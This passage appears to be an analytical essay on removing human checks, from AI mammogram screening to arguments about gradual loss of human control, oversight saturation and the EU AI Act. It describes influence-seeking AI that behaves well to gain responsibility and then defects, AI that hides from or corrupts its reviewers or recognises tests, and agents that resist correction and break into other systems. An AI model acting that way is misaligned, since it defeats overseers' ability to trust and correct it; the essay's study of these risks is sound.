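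The Swedish results seem to support removing more human readers. At the interim stage, mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 accounted for about two-thirds of the readings in the AI group but only six of its 244 cancers. If software had cleared those women without a radiologist, screening would still have found at least 238 cancers, compared with 203 under double reading.

Some doctors already want AI to do more of the reading. In a 2023 study in Stockholm, software working alone matched two radiologists, although people still judged the cases it flagged. The study's senior author, Fredrik Strand, later told AuntMinnie that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads". *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) argues against radiologists who want AI to handle paperwork and leave the images to them. It cites the MASAI trial, but a radiologist read every image in that trial.

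CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) describes a three-year, £10 million trial with nearly 700,000 women. The trial will examine whether software can replace the second human reader of mammograms, according to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026). In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

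The case for keeping human review is strongest when the software flags a possible cancer. Radiologists in MASAI dismissed most of the software's most serious warnings, and without their review many more healthy women would have gone for further tests. For low scores, Lång and colleagues justify human review partly on legal grounds, since it is unclear who would be responsible if software cleared a woman by itself. A change in the rules could remove that barrier.

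If it did, a hospital would need another way to notice when the software started to miss cancers. Rereading a random sample, which can work for code, would be almost useless here, because only about one in 5,000 low-scoring mammograms would contain a cancer that a radiologist could find. Waiting for interval cancers takes up to two years. Running stored mammograms with known outcomes through every new version of the software would be quicker, and Lång and colleagues are keeping the trial's images for that purpose. But those images come from one make of machine, so they could not show whether the software would fail on another.

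## From weaker checks to loss of human control: the argument and its critics

A hospital that lets software clear low-risk mammograms has given up one human check, and it can bring the check back if cancers start to slip through. Some researchers worry about what happens when thousands of organisations give up such checks at about the same time, because each of them may then find it hard to go back. Their accounts differ, but together they rest on five premises:

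1. Firms that keep slow human steps lose business to firms that remove them.
2. Suppliers, customers and regulators then have to match the faster firms' pace.
3. To keep up, they automate their checks as well.
4. Once most of the economy works this way, people can no longer understand it as a whole or stop it.
5. People can't later regain the control they have lost.

If all five premises are true, people could not correct course when automated companies and government agencies did harm, however serious the harm was. The conclusion needs every premise, so modest doubts about each add up. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%, which would still be a large chance of a permanent disaster. Nobody can measure these probabilities, but the arithmetic shows how people who find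 every step fairly plausible can still disagree widely about the conclusion.

### Three accounts of how people lose control

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, wrote an early version of this argument. In the first half of *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), AI gets much better at reaching goals that people can measure than goals they actually care about. For example, a police force can use it to reduce reported crime, which is easier to measure than actual crime. At first people notice the gap and choose a better measure. As the systems get more complex, choosing better measures becomes too hard for people, so they give that job to AI too. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Most people get richer for a while, so even experts disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

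In the second half, training also produces some AI systems that seek influence. They behave well as long as doing so earns them more responsibility. When a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster makes many automated systems fail together, the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating. This is one way automated checks could fail while appearing to work. Christiano offers no data for the scenario and admits he does not know how often training would produce such systems.

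*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) adds to the argument the pressure that automated companies put on everyone else. In Critch's story, software automates most managers' jobs, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other because they can close deals faster, and they form a "production web" that can run without outside suppliers. In one version, human-run banks are too slow for these companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave regulators without records. In another, some banks automate and win the companies' business. Regulators demand more detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. In both versions, production eventually uses up farmland, drinking water and other things that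 people need and machines don't.

Critch varies who automates first to show that the ending stays the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where distracting one walker doesn't stop the rest. If that is right, persuading one company to keep its human checks would achieve little. But the story also assumes that the companies' AI systems have obscure goals left over from training. Without that assumption, owners could tell their companies to stop draining the reservoirs, unless each was afraid to slow down first. So competition alone doesn't lead to extinction in this story.

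*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Wages account for about 60% of the American economy, and consumer spending for about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI did all this work, a government could neglect its citizens without weakening itself. The argument does not assume that AI systems would disobey or seek power.

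Kulveit and colleagues' best evidence is an analogy with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and tend to answer less to their citizens. Even those states still need human soldiers and officials, so the analogy may understate the danger. But the argument only works if AI replaces people in nearly every role, which goes far beyond a legal team that skims contracts. The paper also quotes Critch's personal judgement, from 2024, that there is a 50% chance people will gradually hand over control in a way that leads to extinction.

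### Oversight saturation

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes how the process could start inside a single organisation. It uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which AI agents act faster and in greater numbers than their human overseers can follow. Long before anything visibly fails, reviewers become complacent, approve by reflex and may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work.

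Adding agents makes human review harder in two ways. If ten agents each ask one reviewer for 30 approvals in an eight-hour day, the reviewer has 96 seconds for each request. With 20 agents, the reviewer has 48 seconds. The number of pairs of agents that could pass work to each other also rises from 45 to 190, which makes it harder to trace how a request came about.

An organisation that owns all the agents can at least stop them. When several organisations' agents work together under shared rules, each organisation can stop only its own, and on the open internet nobody is in charge of the whole system. These limits support the fourth premise more concretely than a story about the distant future does, although Reid and colleagues do not predict a catastrophe.

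They recommend that organisations set a maximum workload for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. An organisation that is willing to wait or pay can therefore avoid saturation, so a lot depends on whether waiting or paying would put it at a disadvantage to competitors.

### Do human checks cost firms business?

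The race for speed in trading is the clearest real case of firms gaining a competitive advantage by dropping human checks. In other industries, Amdahl's law limits what a firm gains this way. Suppose a company needs 100 days to bring out a new device: 30 for design, 60 for physical testing and 10 for human review. Dropping the review would make the company only 11% faster, which may not win it many customers. The premise that dropping checks gives firms an advantage is therefore weak wherever manufacturing, deliveries or clinical trials take up most of the time.

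However, AI may shorten those steps too. If design takes three days and better simulations cut testing to 15, review takes 10 of the total 28 days, and dropping it would make the company 56% faster. So as AI improves, the pressure on human checks could grow, even in industries where that pressure is weak now.

Firms also suffer from their own failures, so competition can favour careful ones. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of self-driving cars. Uber and Cruise gave up developing their own robotaxis after serious accidents, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding.

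Many failures are not as easy to see or to trace to a company as a car crash. Suppose reviewing a contract costs a firm $50, including the delay, and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $200,000 loss. The review is worth $200, so a firm that would bear the whole loss should keep it. If customers would bear four-fifths of the loss, the review is worth only $40 to the firm, so the firm saves money by dropping it. Liability also gives a firm a reason to want a check that works, but that check need not be human. After Knight Capital's losses, for example, the industry did not return to approving orders by hand.

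The premise therefore holds only in some markets, most likely those where review takes up much of the total time and someone other than the firm bears the consequences of mistakes.

### Does everyone else have to keep up?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly that technology spreads slowly. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. A new AI model may appear within months, but companies still have to turn it into products, people have to change how they work, and laws have to be updated. They expect this to take decades, with the slowest progress where mistakes are most dangerous. That would give institutions time to adapt, and more and more jobs would consist of controlling AI.

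Some evidence from 2026 supports them. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry and found that firms kept customer-facing agents to narrow tasks, such as extracting information from documents or answering questions from a handbook. The researchers had not yet seen a company deliberately connect agents across several departments. But AI developers have moved much faster. Claude came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research within six months, so a forecast of decades already looks wrong for AI developers, who supply all the other industries.

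How long banks and regulators have to prepare affects whether they fall behind at all. A regulator with 20 years can train new inspectors and build its own tools, but one with two years probably can't. This counts against a reply Critch could make, that it doesn't matter when they fall behind as long as they eventually do.

People may also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, include feedback that worsens the decline but omit feedback that would slow it, such as workers organising, voters changing their minds, and political movements forming around new technology. Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause a sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives.

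This is a fair criticism of how much weight the scenarios give to opposition, but opposition is not missing from them. Christiano expects popular movements for reform but thinks they will be badly directed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies which profit from automation will use the money to influence politics and public opinion, much as the tobacco industry did. Jedlička shows that the future could branch in many directions, but not that resistance would be strong enough. arXiv's limit on submissions is at least a small example of an institution refusing to keep up with the pace, though arXiv had no competitor to fear.

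### Do automated checks weaken control?

AI reviewers could give people more control. Anthropic's software checks more agent actions than any human staff could read, and can block an action before it happens. If checking tools improve faster than the systems they check, automating the checks could make the whole economy safer.

Christiano compares such defences to an immune system and thinks they work only while the defender knows more than the system it is watching. An AI that can outthink its reviewer could hide from or corrupt it. If the AI is too sophisticated for people to judge, the reviewer must also be an AI, which raises the same worry about the reviewer.

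Even without such scheming, AI reviewers with the same blind spots could let harmful actions through. Suppose agents take 1,000 harmful actions and two AI reviewers each miss 5% of them. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, two or three harmful actions get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 50 do. A company that buys its agents and both reviewers from one supplier may be closer to 50.

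Reid and colleagues warn that monitoring can also teach agents to conceal things if training rewards them for satisfying the monitor, so they advise developers to keep the monitor's scores out of training. They also suggest planting known errors among the items that human overseers review and counting how many the overseers catch. The same method would work for AI reviewers. It is a good measure of how well reviewers catch ordinary mistakes, but it is less reliable against an AI that can recognise a test.

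### Can a law keep a person in place?

A law that requires human oversight removes the advantage of dropping it, at least over rivals under the same law. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does this for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or judges who should get a loan. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

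- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, which are likely to be among the main users.

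None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the stated reason was to have technical standards and other support ready first. The bodies writing the standards had missed their August 2025 deadline. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) adds that the amendments also aimed to reduce the burden on business. The delay is weak evidence that legal checks give way to economic pressure, because easing that burden was not the only reason for it and the duties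 survived.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum workload, so it doesn't guarantee that human reviewers have enough time for oversight. Suppose a bank gives one loan officer 600 AI recommendations to review in an eight-hour day, or 48 seconds each. The officer could have a stop button, training in automation bias and authority to overrule the software, and still not have time to read an applicant's file.

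Article 26 separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court could decide that support includes time, or that 48 seconds is too short for effective oversight. The technical standards could also set workload limits like those Reid and colleagues recommend. Until one of these happens, a company might meet the rule with approvals that involve almost no real review.

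The Act also leaves out many important checkpoints. It excludes purely military systems, and its high-risk list doesn't include stock trading or code review at an AI developer. Kulveit and colleagues think rules of this kind will mostly serve as stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it, and countries without the rule may grow faster. That underrates the influence of a large market like the EU, where foreign companies have to follow the rules to sell. A stopgap would also be valuable if it gave people time to develop better checks.

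Even when a human overseer is guaranteed, oversight can fail if the surrounding arrangements are bad enough. In another of Critch's stories, two countries use AI to detect attacks by each other. In one version, the system retaliates automatically after a false alarm and a war follows. In the other, a person has to act on the warning but has orders to retaliate, so the war still happens.

### Could people still stop it?

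People can stop a system they don't understand. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading in 2010 before anyone knew why the price was falling, and OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In both cases the organisation had authority over the system and could tolerate the interruption.

Correcting a system without switching it off is harder. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in which four AI agents shared a group chat and files. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. The agents took the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A person finally ended the search. The experiment used 2025 models and the only harm was wasted time, but the agents were hard to correct even though nobody had to worry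 about the consequences of turning them off.

A government that wanted to stop automated food distribution would have to consider the people who depend on it. In Critch's version of the production web with automated banks, a government could shut the web down only by fighting both the companies and the people who rely on them. Societies already depend on supply chains that nobody understands as a whole, and they manage because people at each stage know their own part and can object when something looks wrong. Kulveit and colleagues fear losing this human knowledge and ability to object. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each one. Competition to automate encourages companies to use more systems and put less human work into each.

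### Accidents and lasting loss of control

The argument often merges loss of control with catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for instance, describes gradual loss of control as small disruptions that weaken a society until some event triggers a catastrophe. But a society can have many terrible accidents and still be able to learn from them. It can also lose control without any accident, as in a prosperous future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, where people live comfortably but no longer decide much.

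| | More accidents | Lasting inability to correct course |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A missed error causes a crash, a leak or a wrongful death | Officials order a change and the automated systems don't carry it out |
| Premises it needs | Checks get weaker in some organisations | All five |
| Sign that it is happening | More escaped errors and greater losses | Organisations try to restore human checks and can't |
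| What helps | More review time, better tools, liability | Trained staff, manual alternatives, authority to stop |

Christiano distinguishes the catastrophe he fears from a normal accident, after which people can repair the damage and change the rules. In the catastrophe, powerful systems that seek influence remain, and people probably can't get rid of them.

Rasmussen's account of organisations drifting towards the limits of safe operation supports the prediction of more accidents, which weaker review is enough to cause. The account gives much less support to the fifth premise, because an accident usually shows people where the limit was. For the loss of control to last, something has to prevent them from acting on that knowledge. AI systems might resist, anyone who slowed down might lose out to competitors, or nobody might be left who could do the work.

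The last of these is the easiest to check in advance. An organisation can compare how long it would take to restore a human check with how long it could operate safely without the AI. A hospital whose software started missing cancers could put radiologists back on low-risk mammograms within weeks if it still employed enough of them. If it had stopped training them years earlier, recovery would take years, and until then it would have to keep using the faulty software or stop screening. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a share of decisions for people, so that they keep the skills to oversee the rest. This slows work somewhat every day, and a firm under pressure might see it as waste until it needed those people.
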